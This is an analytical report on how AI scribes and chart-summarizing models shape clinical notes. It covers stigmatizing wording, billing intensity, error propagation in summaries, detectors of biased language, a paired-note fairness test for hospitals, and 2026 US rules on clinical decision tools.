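Two weeks after he goes home, the cellulitis patient might see his family doctor at a clinic that uses an ambient AI scribe. The scribe drafts the note, the doctor edits and signs it, and it goes into his chart. When another doctor later asks an AI assistant to summarize the chart, one model is summarizing another model's writing, and nothing in the text shows which sentences the scribe wrote. If the hospital trains a model on its notes, the scribe's wording becomes training data. Researchers have studied several steps of this loop separately, but nobody seems to have followed it for more than one round.

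### Scribes already use old notes

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes how Abridge, a widely used AI scribe, works. Speech recognition transcribes the recording of a visit. A second system then drafts a note from the transcript, the patient's earlier visit notes and existing diagnoses, so an outdated line in last year's note could shape this year's draft.

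Another program compares the draft with the transcript and corrects or removes statements that the conversation doesn't support. In Abridge's own tests, it caught 97% of invented statements, compared with 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It is less clear what happens to a diagnosis from an earlier note if nobody mentioned it during the visit. Doctors can also click on any part of the note to see the matching passage of the transcript, but the hospital network in the study keeps recordings and transcripts for only 30 days, so by the next annual visit nobody can check the note against what the patient said.

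Doctors in that network kept the AI draft in only 29% of recorded sessions. When they accepted AI text, they left 83% of it unchanged on average, and that share grew as they gained experience. Aslim and colleagues think doctors learned to structure their visits so the drafts came out better. Doctors may also have checked the drafts less carefully, and we can't tell these explanations apart from acceptance rates.

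Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 test of scribes on simulated visits, in which the transcripts contained an average of 13.9 errors and 19.5% of these reached the note. That is almost three errors per note, on average, before the doctor edits it.

### Predictable wording

In *A machine learning model using clinical notes to identify physician fatigue* (2025), published in *Nature Communications*, notes written by a language model scored 74% higher on predicted fatigue than notes written by physicians. The researchers trained the scoring model on notes from 129,228 emergency visits to recognize notes by doctors who had worked on at least five of the previous seven days. It also gave higher scores to notes from overnight shifts and from shifts with many patients. For each standard deviation increase in the score, the share of heart attack tests that came back positive fell by 19%, a sign that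 doctors were choosing the wrong patients to test.

Predictable wording was the strongest sign of fatigue. The researchers had a language model predict each word of a note from the words before it, then averaged the loss, which was lower for notes by tired doctors. Tired doctors also used fewer words like "believe" and "think", and more like "clear" and "never". Language models write predictably too, because they build text out of words they assign high probability. A fatigue score that relies on predictability therefore rises both when a doctor is tired and when a model wrote the note.

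A preprint of the same study, *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue* (Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan, 2023), shows where the 74% probably comes from. The table gives the results for the section of the note on the history of the patient's illness. The third column gives the typical probability per token, calculated from the average loss assuming natural logarithms.

| Who wrote the history | Average loss | Typical probability per token | Fatigue score compared with the average note |
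|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.61 | 20% | 66% below |
| Model, words drawn at random by probability | 1.33 | 26% | 8% above |
| Model, always the most probable word | 0.60 | 55% | 189% above |

The published figure is probably a difference between two percentages rather than a ratio of scores, since 66% below average and 8% above average are 74 points apart. The preprint's abstract gives 17%, but its main text already gives 74%.

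The preprint's test was also very unlike the work of a modern scribe. The writer was GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, fine-tuned on the hospital's notes. It received only the opening of each note and had to make up the rest of the patient's history. Part of the result was built into the method, because the same fine-tuned model also measured predictability, and text drawn from a model's own probabilities is, on average, more predictable to that model than text from another writer. University of Chicago's *Can a Doctor’s Notes Reveal When They’re Tired?* says the team tested "popular AI language models", but the preprint's comparison used only GPT-2. A scribe that works from a real conversation may score quite differently.

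The fatigue score is also a weak measure for any single note. In the preprint, the model distinguished overworked doctors' notes from rested doctors' notes with an AUC of only 60.1%, and the heart attack result came from 1,017 tested patients. Still, the score seems to capture something about how much attention a doctor paid to a patient. Hsu and colleagues report that notes about Black patients scored 12% higher, and notes about Hispanic patients 21% higher, than notes about White patients, although the doctors' recent workloads were the same for all groups. They suggest that when a doctor's words are easy to predict from other patients' notes, the doctor may be seeing the patient as a generic case.

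Predictable notes can still be good in some respects. In *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation*, a small pilot in children's occupational therapy, notes written with AI help scored higher than handwritten ones on every quality criterion except conciseness. The therapists said notes drafted with Microsoft's Copilot were longer and had more "fluff" than those from a model built for the purpose.

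### Stigmatizing terms in AI answers

Yichen Wang and colleagues studied stigmatizing language in AI answers in the *Journal of Addiction Medicine*. Mass General Brigham's press release, *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language*, describes how they put 60 questions about alcohol and drug problems to 14 models. Physicians checked the answers against guidelines from two national institutes. They found stigmatizing terms in 35.4% of the answers, and in 6.3% when the prompt steered the models towards better wording. The press release calls this an 88% reduction in likelihood, which matches the fall in the odds, but the share of answers with stigmatizing terms fell by 82%.

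The models were answering general questions, without a patient's chart or a recorded visit. The guidelines are also strict enough to advise against "alcoholism" and "habit", and Mass General Brigham points out that the names of both institutes break the rules too, because they include the words "Abuse" and "Alcoholism". We can therefore infer little from the 35% figure about how often a model would insult a patient in a note.

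According to *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a 2026 review, the models in the study used labels such as "addict" and "alcoholic" particularly often when the user's question contained them. A model that summarizes a chart full of such labels would probably repeat them too.

### Who adds the critical words?

Zhou and colleagues found that the share of sections with a listed stigmatizing term rose from 21.4% in scribes' drafts to 24.0% in the final notes. This increase suggests that clinicians add stigma to neutral drafts, but the word counts support a milder conclusion.

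One of the list's 251 terms, "control", accounts for 6,935 of the 19,877 matches in the drafts, or 35%. Most of these are presumably harmless, as in Himmelstein and colleagues' count. Together, "control", "believes", "unsure", "failure" and "declined" account for 75% of the matches. The table shows how often clinicians added or removed some of the terms.

| Term | Added by clinicians | Removed by clinicians |
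|---|---|---|
| control | 831 | 1,101 |
| believes | 481 | 619 |
| unsure | 252 | 474 |
| states | 1,176 | 67 |
| apparently | 853 | 8 or fewer |
| declined | 593 | 229 |
| refused | 109 | 12 |
| poor historian | 11 | 8 or fewer |

Excluding "control", the final notes contained 3,770 more matches than the drafts, and "states" and "apparently" made up nearly two-thirds of that increase. "States" is usually as ordinary as "reports". "Apparently" is harder to judge because a doctor may use it for something learned second-hand, as in "apparently had a scan elsewhere", or to hint at disbelief.

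Among the 30 terms clinicians added most often, the clearly critical ones were "refused", "refuses", "unreliable", "adamant", "nonadherence" and "poor historian". Clinicians rarely added these six terms (176 times, or about once in every 375 sections), but they removed them at most 52 times, so on balance their edits added judgement of the patient's behaviour. They did remove some harsh words the scribes had written, including "drunk" 13 times.

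Clinicians also had far more chances to add a listed term than to remove one, since 79% of the draft sections contained none. They removed every listed term from 17% of the sections that had any, but added at least one to only 8% of the sections that had none.

The study covers only outpatient clinics at the University of California, Irvine, and leaves out about a third of the original pairs because the final section was empty. Zhou and colleagues didn't analyse the notes by the patient's race. They also had no recordings, so they can't say whether a word like "believes" or "drunk" in a scribe's text came from the patient, the doctor or the software.

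### Writing for billers and lawyers again

For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the same university about their edits in January and February 2026. Most were heavy users of Abridge. Twenty-five gave reasons related to billing, legal protection or matching the wording to the evidence.

Clinicians added detail when they edited for billing. One oncology clinician said that consent discussions had to "list everything, just to be able to bill". A neurosurgeon made sure the history stated how many weeks of physical therapy the patient had tried, because the insurer wouldn't approve an operation without it. Others recorded treatments they had discussed and rejected, since the time spent talking counts towards the fee.

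Legal caution mostly took the form of hedges. One specialist had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", for legal protection in case lupus turned up later. A reader who knows the habit will take this as a no, but a model or a doctor in another specialty could take it as an open question.

Clinicians added other hedges to correct the scribe. Several complained that it turned a possibility into a fact, and one said the draft presented a diagnosis as confirmed unless the doctor said aloud that tests were meant to confirm it. Some drafts contained worse mistakes. One recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's own, and another included a chemotherapy order for a different patient because a nurse had come in to discuss it. If left uncorrected, such a mistake would reach later readers of the chart under a doctor's signature.

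Some clinicians had also begun to describe aloud where a patient was pointing, or to say "lungs are clear", so that the scribe would record it. This at least requires the doctor to say the words, unlike a template that fills in a normal examination automatically. But the transcript can't show whether the doctor listened to the lungs first.

The interviews can't show how common each kind of edit is. The participants were volunteers at one institution. The researchers also showed them sample edits from earlier work, including changes in certainty, and these may have prompted some of the answers. Clinicians also cut text, and many found the drafts too long. In Zhou's data, the average section barely changed in length, from 205 words to 210.

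### Bills after scribes arrive

If scribes make it easier to document everything that supports a higher fee, bills should rise, and several studies suggest they do. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco who got a scribe with 867 who didn't, before and after the scribes were introduced. The data covered 1.2 million visits from January 2023 to April 2025. The study counted relative value units (RVUs), the points Medicare uses to set the price of each service.

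Physicians with an AI scribe billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) a week than those without one, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates, and insurers did not deny their claims more often. They also saw 0.80 more patients a week. A routine follow-up is worth roughly 1.3 to 1.9 RVUs for the physician's work alone, so the extra visits would explain more than half of the gain. The increase per visit was 0.04 RVUs, at most about 3%. The study can't show whether that increase came from more care, more accurate billing or exaggeration. Physicians also chose when to use the tool.

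Aslim and colleagues found a larger effect, with monthly RVUs for physicians' work rising by about 20%. Doctors saw five or six more patients a month, compared with about three and a half more in San Francisco, and billed about three more visits a month at the two highest levels of complexity. The researchers describe this as a shift towards complex cases and argue that it reflects care that doctors delivered, because the scribe records each visit more completely. But a more complete note can also justify a higher fee for the same visit. And if about half of a doctor's visits were already at the top two levels, about three of the five or six extra visits would be at those levels without any shift.

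The data company Trilliant Health found more high-level billing codes at six health systems after they adopted AI scribes, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* says doctors may have billed too little before, partly for fear of breaking the law against false claims. The trend also predates the scribes, as the share of emergency visits billed at the second-highest level rose from 32.5% in 2018 to 39.6% in 2023.

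Vendors now advertise the financial benefit of AI scribes. *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and coding in *npj Digital Medicine*, quotes a July 2025 announcement in which Ambience Healthcare said its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". In *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, clinicians who commented valued help with coding and payment language, but several doubted that scribes let them see more patients.

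None of these billing studies examined how the text of the notes changed, which is what matters for a model that later reads the chart. The most likely effect is longer lists of diagnoses. Guo and colleagues report that scribes sometimes turned a passing remark into a separate diagnosis or split one condition into several. A clinician editing for accuracy would delete these, but the payment rules give clinicians less reason to do so.

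### AI summaries inside the chart

The most direct test of the loop is Liu and colleagues' November 2026 experiment with padded records, which involved no training. Seven openly available models each read the records and wrote the hospital course for every stay, and the researchers compared the results with what the doctors had written.

To imitate a chart with AI-written text, the researchers had another model summarize the notes written up to a given point and inserted the summary there. They repeated this until the summaries made up 5% to 50% of the record. In control versions, they inserted the same amount of either template text or text copied from earlier human notes.

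When half the record was AI summaries, a judging model rated the accuracy of the main reader's output 0.47 points lower on a 1-to-5 scale than when the padding was copied snippets, and 0.43 points lower than when it was template text. These losses are modest, about half the variation between two attempts by the same model on the same record. But the effect appeared in all seven readers, including one that was reading its own summaries.

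Liu and colleagues also had a model reword the copied human text without changing its content. That version did no measurable harm, so predictable AI wording seems to matter little by itself. The harm came from the content of the AI summaries. When the record included them, the model reading it wrote longer hospital courses with more claims, and a smaller share of those claims matched the doctor's version. At 25% padding, that share was 3.7 percentage points lower than with copied problem lists. Outright contradictions hardly increased.

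A claim counted as matching only if the doctor's own summary supported it, so many of the extra claims may be true details that the doctor considered unimportant. The extra claims probably appear because each AI summary repeats minor facts, which the reader then treats as worth including. Human copying did not have the same effect here, though it might be expected to. The difference may be that the AI summaries were prompted to include supporting detail.

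### How a hedge travels

In the other part of the experiment, a model added one unsupported, hedged diagnosis to a record to test how far a single misleading phrase would spread. Doctors sometimes mention a diagnosis they don't believe. Liu and colleagues give the example of a doctor who, because the patient keeps asking, writes that a cancer is unlikely to have returned. A scribe could record this as a serious possibility, much as a later reader could misunderstand "low suspicion for lupus".

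The main reader summarized each record with and without the inserted diagnosis. The table shows how often the diagnosis appeared only in the summary of the altered record.

| Inserted diagnosis | Share of summaries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Often accompanies the patient's main illness | 24.6% | 16.8–32.4% |
| Seldom accompanies it | 16.1% | 10.9–22.2% |

The difference between the rows is not statistically significant, so an unlikely diagnosis may get through almost as easily as a plausible one.

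The prompt told the models to keep every hedge as the notes had it, and at most 0.6% of summaries presented the inserted diagnosis as confirmed, so in one sense the models did nothing wrong. Their faithfulness to the notes may explain why the two models with the highest accuracy ratings repeated the inserted diagnoses most often, while the one with the lowest rating repeated them least. Hospitals can't count on newer models to correct errors that are already in the notes.

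The length of the insertion also mattered. When a second model wrote the insertions, the rates fell to 10.2% and 8.3%, probably because it typically added 5 or 6 words, compared with 16 for the first model. Insertions of similar length from the two models got through at similar rates.

The experiment has several limits. The researchers asked for the unsupported diagnoses, so the results don't show how often a real scribe would add one unprompted. About 95% of the insertions used the exact title from the billing codes, which doctors seldom do, and a formal title may stand out to a model. One of the three researchers was the clinician who judged whether the inserted diagnoses were unsupported. The experiment tested only open models as readers, and the notes predate AI scribes.

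The experiment also stopped after one round, while a real chart keeps the original note. Suppose a scribe writes "possible lupus" once and staff request five summaries over the next year. If each summary had an independent 24.6% chance of repeating the phrase, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − (1 − 0.246)⁵ = 76%

Real summaries wouldn't be independent. If some phrases nearly always get through and others never do, the figure would stay close to 25%. But any summary a doctor pastes into the chart adds another mention for the next model to read.

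### Training on AI-written notes

Liu and colleagues contrast their experiment with work on models trained on their own output, including a 2024 study in *Nature* that found such models get worse with each generation. One reason is that the software often makes a model's choices less random than its probabilities imply, using a setting called temperature. At a temperature T below 1, a choice between two phrases changes like this:

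new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

Suppose 3% of human notes mention a rare finding and the rest say it is absent. A model that learned this perfectly and wrote at a temperature of 0.7, the setting Liu and colleagues used for their main note-writing model, would mention the finding in 0.7% of its notes. A second model trained only on those notes and used at the same temperature would mention it in 0.08%, making the finding almost 40 times rarer than in the human notes.

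This calculation overstates the danger from AI scribes because it describes a model that writes without evidence, as GPT-2 did in the fatigue study. A scribe has a recording, so a rash the doctor mentions will usually reach the note, however rare it is. Rare details that nobody says aloud are most at risk of being lost. The danger is also smaller because hospitals would mix AI-drafted notes with human ones, and clinicians edit the drafts.

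Abridge doesn't update its models automatically from doctors' edits, so a "refused" that a doctor types into a draft doesn't go straight back into the scribe. It can still reach a hospital's own model if the hospital trains on signed notes. MIMIC-III has no AI-written text because its notes end in 2012. A collection of notes from 2026 would contain a great deal of it, and a developer could separate it from the human text only if the record system had tracked which sentences the scribe wrote.

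## Can biased wording be removed before a model sees it?

To keep phrases such as "claims pain is 9/10" away from its models, a hospital has to find them among millions of notes and then delete, reword or mark them. In tests, detectors find most explicit stigmatizing phrases, but because few notes contain them, most of what the detectors flag in ordinary use would be false alarms. Rewriting can remove medical facts along with the tone. Hospitals can also change how the wording gets into notes, and test how much the wording affects the assistant they use.

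### Word lists, trained classifiers and prompted models

The simplest detector flags any note that contains a word from a list. It takes less than a thousandth of a second, but it can't distinguish a "junky" cough from an insult. A fine-tuned classifier learns the difference from thousands of labelled examples. A prompted model gets no further training, only an instruction and sometimes guidelines or a few examples.

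Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, compared the three on intensive care notes from MIMIC-III. They searched for terms about alcohol and drugs that the US National Institute on Drug Abuse advises against, and reviewed the matches with an addiction specialist. They did not count a term if the doctor was quoting the patient, as in "he feels 'stinking drunk'". This gave 38,552 stigmatizing notes, and they added the same number of others, for a total of 77,104. The prompted and fine-tuned detectors both used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each score is the average of two F1 scores, one for stigmatizing notes and one for the rest.

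| Detector | All test notes | Only test notes with a listed term |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Prompted, with guidelines | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The word list did surprisingly badly, given that the researchers had found the stigmatizing notes by searching for listed terms. Their baseline compared single words with the list, so it probably missed phrases such as "alcohol abuse". A better search would narrow the gap on the full test set, but it would not help much on the harder notes, which all contain a listed term and require the detector to judge how the doctor used it.

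The researchers also labelled notes without a listed term as harmless, so the test can't show how often a detector misses an unlisted insult. The specialist checked the detections counted as false alarms and judged that 10 of the fine-tuned model's 93 and 22 of the prompted model's 186 were correct.

Labelling thousands of notes is expensive, and a prompted model may need only a few examples. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* tested this on 5,043 sentences from MIMIC-IV that contained potentially stigmatizing words. A model fine-tuned on 3,543 of them reached an F1 score of 0.931. Llama 3 reached 0.901 with 32 examples in its prompt, and the best model without examples reached 0.858. Five models with a generic prompt averaged 0.75, which is lower than the 0.78 a detector would score by flagging every sentence, because 64% of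 the sentences were stigmatizing.

The same researchers compared accuracy between patient groups. If a detector misses more stigmatizing sentences about one group, a clean-up would leave more of them in that group's charts. On average, the fine-tuned models' detection rates differed by up to 3.7 points by sex, 7.7 by age and 4.6 by race, while the prompted models' differed by no more than 1.3. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* concludes that prompting is fairer than fine-tuning.

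The groups are too small to establish this. Only 69 of the stigmatizing sentences were about Asian patients, so a single sentence changes that group's detection rate by at least 1.4 points. The fine-tuned models were tested on only about 1,000 sentences, so for a group the size of the youngest patients, a gap of 7.7 points comes to about five sentences. A hospital would have to check for such gaps in its own notes.

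### The case for fine-tuning

Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) favour fine-tuning over prompting in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*. Three clinicians labelled 1,015 short passages from obstetric notes at Mount Sinai in New York as stigmatizing, privileging (praising the patient) or neutral. GatorTron, fine-tuned on part of this set, reached an F1 score of 0.96 on the rest. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.34 with a plain instruction, 0.78 when the prompt also named the word to judge, and 0.84 with optimized instructions and examples.

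GatorTron's lead shrank at another hospital. On 275 passages from MIMIC-IV, which cover many specialties, GatorTron fell to 0.66 and the best-prompted version of the same Llama model fell to 0.59. Landi and colleagues attribute this to differences between specialties. In obstetrics, "difficult" often describes a delivery, as in "difficult extraction", while in the Boston notes it appeared in "difficult historian".

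That is plausible, but the two sets were also sampled differently. The New York passages were a random sample in which 13 of the 55 listed words never appeared. The Boston set had five passages for every word, so the model had to judge words that weren't in its training data. The hospital also changed along with the specialty, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Whatever the cause, a detector that scores 0.96 in one department needs a new test before another department relies on it.

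A different weakness of prompted detectors is that small changes to the prompt can reverse their behaviour. Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, ran two Llama models on 3,643 hospital notes, about half of them stigmatizing. They varied the randomness setting and included either no examples or six in the prompt. The table shows the results at the lowest randomness.

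| Model and prompt | Stigmatizing notes flagged | Other notes left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, six examples | 94.1% | 47.4% |
| 8 billion parameters, no examples | 15.2% | 98.3% |
| 3 billion parameters, six examples | 28.9% | 94.2% |
| 3 billion parameters, no examples | 2.0% | 99.7% |

When given six examples, the larger model went from flagging hardly anything to flagging more than half of the harmless notes. Its overall accuracy of 70.2% was the highest of the 12 combinations, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 51.1%. Changing the randomness setting had much less effect.

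Xavier and colleagues also report that accuracy varied by type of note, from 69.4% for emergency department notes to 55.8% for care plans. Most of that difference arises because stigmatizing notes made up a third of the emergency notes but 60% of the care plans. The detectors missed most stigmatizing notes in both types, flagging 39% of them in emergency notes and 35% in care plans, so their accuracy was lower where such notes were more common.

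All of these studies used open models, most of them from 2024 or earlier. Newer models would probably do better, but when biased wording is rare, even a low false-positive rate could mean that many of the flagged passages are false alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

Two numbers describe a detector's reliability. Sensitivity is the share of stigmatizing notes that it flags, and specificity is the share of other notes that it leaves alone. Suppose both are 95%, and 2.5% of notes are stigmatizing, as in Himmelstein and colleagues' count. Of 10,000 notes, 250 are stigmatizing, and the detector flags about 238 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,750, or about 488. The share of alarms that are right is

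238 / (238 + 488) = 33%

A doctor who writes ten notes a day would get about three alarms every four days, and two of the three would be false. The next table shows how the share of alarms that are false changes with the frequency of stigmatizing notes and the specificity, with sensitivity fixed at 95%.

| Share of notes that are stigmatizing | Alarms that are right, 95% specificity | Alarms that are right, 99% specificity |
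|---|---|---|
| 0.82% (Beach and colleagues' count) | 14% | 44% |
| 2.5% (Himmelstein and colleagues' count) | 33% | 71% |
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 95% | 99% |

The effect also appears in real notes. Sethi and colleagues tried their fine-tuned detector on 288,130 intensive care notes from the University of Wisconsin, of which 0.72% were stigmatizing by their labels. It had scored 0.978 on a balanced sample of these notes, but it scored 0.759 on all of them. The two scores imply that it flagged roughly 5,600 notes, of which about 2,000 (36%) were stigmatizing. It wrongly flagged only about one harmless note in 80, but there were 286,058 of them. The simple word list scored 0.699, so the fine-tuned model had lost most of its advantage.

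Searching for listed words first and having a classifier judge only the matches can reduce false alarms. If 64% of the matches are stigmatizing, as in the MIMIC-IV sentences, then 97% of the matches flagged by a classifier with 95% sensitivity and specificity will be stigmatizing. However, this method misses any stigmatizing phrase that isn't on the list.

Asking the detector to reconsider may help too. When Sethi and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model to explain its 93 false alarms, it withdrew 45 of them. They did not ask it to explain its correct alarms, so nobody knows how many of those it would have withdrawn.

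False alarms matter less when a developer uses a detector to filter training notes, because losing one harmless note in 20 does little damage if the losses are random. But the losses probably aren't random, because a detector trained on words about addiction will raise more false alarms in the charts of patients with addictions. Deleting those notes would leave a model with less information about these patients.

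### Rewrite the note or warn the reader?

Some phrases can be rewritten without losing anything a doctor needs. For example, "claims pain is 9/10, wants oxycodone" can become "rates his pain 9/10 and asks for oxycodone". In a psychiatric note, however, the doubt may be the medical finding. If a patient "believes his neighbours are poisoning his food", a rewrite that removes the doubt would record the poisoning as fact and lose the evidence of a delusion.

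*Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* examines errors in such rewrites. Researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to rewrite 63 notes in empathetic, nonjudgmental language while strictly preserving the content. They also limited each rewrite to 512 tokens, or under 400 words, so a longer note would have had to lose something regardless of the instructions. Newer models would probably follow the instructions better, but they still have to judge which details matter.

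The Johns Hopkins experiment, where rewriting helped less than longer reasoning, required the models to make that judgement. Huang and colleagues told them to remove language that maligns the patient, including social, economic or demographic details that are "not clinically relevant". A model following this instruction might delete "sleeps in his car" from the cellulitis patient's note. The phrase could prejudice a reader, but it also explains why he can't keep the leg raised or the wound clean.

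Rewriting can also hide mistreatment. Suppose staff write "drug seeking" for three days while the cellulitis patient's pain gets worse, and he turns out to have a deep infection that needed surgery on the first day. The original words help explain the delay, and the patient, a court and the hospital's safety team may need them. A hospital that measures racial differences in how its notes are worded needs them too. Any rewriting should therefore produce a temporary copy for the model and leave the signed note unchanged. Even then, a model that reads only the copy couldn't explain why the diagnosis came late.

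The alternative is to leave the note as it is and mark the phrase, for example with "the author doubts the patient's account; no test result supports this". Marking deletes nothing, so marking a phrase by mistake does little harm. But the mark could draw attention to the suspicion. The closest evidence comes from Singh and colleagues' exam questions, where telling models to ignore how the patient speaks recovered little of the lost accuracy. Nobody seems to have tested warnings attached to particular phrases in a chart.

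For now, a cautious hospital could rewrite only the biased phrases that have an exact neutral equivalent, mark the others, and keep the original note one click away.

Neither approach deals with stigma that doesn't come from a single phrase. In *From Context to Care*, Haldar, Bear Don't Walk and Akter (2025) describe a note saying that a patient "discussed using tobacco in cultural ceremonies" and received advice on the dangers of smoking. A detector would probably not flag the note, though it arguably treats a cultural practice as a bad habit. They also argue that no wording is correct for everyone, since patients, clinicians and communities disagree about which terms are respectful.

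A planned system called ENGAGE takes some account of this. Its 2025 research protocol, *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care*, describes plans to interview home care nurses and patients about which terms to avoid, then compare several methods for replacing them. There are no results yet.

### Changing how the wording gets in

Changing a template may be the easiest first step, because one edit changes every later note written from it. In Sethi and colleagues' collection, the two most common stigmatizing terms were "etoh abuse" (alcohol abuse), in 16,630 notes, and "alcohol abuse", in 11,848. Doctors probably copied many of these from one day's problem list to the next. If the record system offered "alcohol use disorder" as the standard entry, much of the wording the detector flags would never appear. New York's city hospitals are already changing similar wording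 in their templates. Template changes wouldn't remove words that doctors type themselves, such as "claims".

Limits on copying would stop one doctor's doubt from spreading through the chart, but past bans on copy-paste did not last. A narrower rule might be easier to accept: the record system could check only pasted text and prompt the doctor to confirm any flagged phrase. Typing would not be interrupted. This idea is untested, like most proposals for changing how doctors write.

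Sethi and colleagues suggest alerts that point out biased phrases while the doctor is drafting. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* warns that doctors who feel watched may leave out relevant details to avoid a flag. It recommends offering neutral alternatives and presenting the tool as education, not punishment. Haldar and colleagues agree that the aim should be awareness.

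Doctors could also learn to ignore live alerts, because two out of three would be false alarms. A private monthly summary would be slower, but a colleague could remove the false alarms before the doctor sees it.

Notes drafted by an AI scribe should be checked for biased wording when the doctor signs them. Zhou and colleagues found that clinicians added "refused" and "poor historian" to the drafts more often than they removed them, and a filter on the draft alone would miss those additions.

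### Labels on AI-written text

A label on each sentence could record whether the doctor typed it, a template inserted it, a scribe drafted it and no one edited it, or someone pasted it from an earlier note, along with that note's date. Epic's log already holds some of this information for whole notes. Sentence labels would let an assistant skip earlier AI summaries, which made models' accounts of hospital stays slightly less accurate in Liu and colleagues' experiment. They would also let a developer choose training text by its source.

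Labels have limits. If a doctor changes two words of a scribe's sentence, the system needs a rule for which of them to label as its author. A label may also disappear when someone copies the text into a letter or another hospital's records. A label gives a sentence's origin, not its accuracy, so a reader might trust "typed by the doctor" too much. In the invented note, for example, the doctor may well have typed "claims" himself.

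### A paired-note test

Detectors and rewrites all miss some biased wording, so a hospital also needs to measure how much the remaining wording changes its assistant's advice. It can use the comparison described earlier, in which a clinician writes a neutral version of a real chart and the assistant answers the same question from both versions. Four precautions make the result more trustworthy.

1. **Check the neutral version.** A second clinician, who doesn't know which version is the original, checks that the two match medically.
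2. **Add a control.** For some charts, the clinician also writes a third version with the wording changed but the tone kept, to show how much any rewording shifts the answers.
3. **Set the tolerance in advance.** The hospital decides how large a shift it will accept before it runs the test, because any result can look acceptable afterwards.
4. **Run the assistant as doctors use it,** with the same prompt, settings and search tools, and with each version several times to measure random variation.

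Suppose a hospital tests 400 pairs and sets a tolerance of 3 percentage points. In 22 pairs, the assistant recommends less care for the original than for the neutral version, and in 8 pairs it recommends more. The net shift is

(22 − 8) / 400 = 3.5 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 6.2 points. The assistant fails the test, and the wording very probably has a real effect. If both counts had been 15, the net shift would have been zero, with an interval of about 2.7 points either way, and the assistant would have narrowly passed.

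The hospital should also report the results by race, sex, age and main language, because an acceptable average can hide a large shift in one group. Each group needs roughly as many pairs as the whole test. With only 50 pairs from one group and the same rate of changed answers, the interval is about 7.6 points either way, far too wide for a tolerance of 3. At ten minutes a pair, 400 pairs take about 67 hours of a clinician's time, which is manageable for one test but needs planning for several groups.

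The pairs can be reused, so repeating the test takes little work. The hospital should run it again after every model update. It should also do so after any change to the prompt, since adding six examples greatly changed the detector's performance in Xavier and colleagues' study. The hospital should not share the pairs with the vendor, who could train the model to pass the test without making it any fairer on other charts.

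### What the law requires in 2026

The main US rule is 45 CFR 92.210. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in May 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule covers patient care decision support tools, which include software and even paper triage flowcharts, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), hospitals have an "ongoing duty" to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of these tools. Hospitals had to comply by May 1, 2025.

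The rule is still in force. On October 22, 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's June 2 notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those parts, and 92.210 is not among them. HHS confirmed that the other provisions remain in effect.

It is less clear how strictly HHS will enforce 92.210. The American College of Radiology noted in 2025 that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and reorganized itself. On July 24, 2026, HHS also removed liability for unintentional discriminatory effects from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, points out that this change applies only to Title VI. Still, HHS may be reluctant to pursue unintentional discrimination under 92.210 after removing liability for it from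 the Title VI regulations.

It is also unclear how the rule applies to biased wording. An assistant that reads a whole chart receives the patient's age, sex and often race, so the duty to identify tools probably covers it if it recommends treatment. A summarizing tool that makes no recommendations is a harder case. A model that receives notes with no mention of race is also a harder case, because Adam and colleagues showed that such a model could still infer race from other words. The word "claims" is not a measure of any listed characteristic, although clinicians use such words more often about Black patients. Under any of these readings, a hospital that runs the paired-note test would have good evidence that it made reasonable efforts.

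Another federal safeguard is about to end. Since January 2025, developers of certified record software that offers a predictive tool have had to disclose 31 facts about the tool, including its training data, known risks and validation. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that a new rule, HTI-5, removes this requirement and the developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* lists the rule's effective date as December 28, 2026.

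The office responsible for the rule argued that clinicians rarely opened these disclosures, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the nondiscrimination rule. Most public commenters opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the main readers were hospital safety and purchasing teams. But many decision support tools inside record systems fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices, so the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal protection left for them.

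Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 disclosures into their purchase contracts and to require them again with each model update. For a model that reads or learns from notes, a hospital could add its own terms requiring the vendor to disclose whether the training notes included copied or AI-drafted text, and to announce each update early enough for staff to rerun the paired notes before the new version is used for patients.
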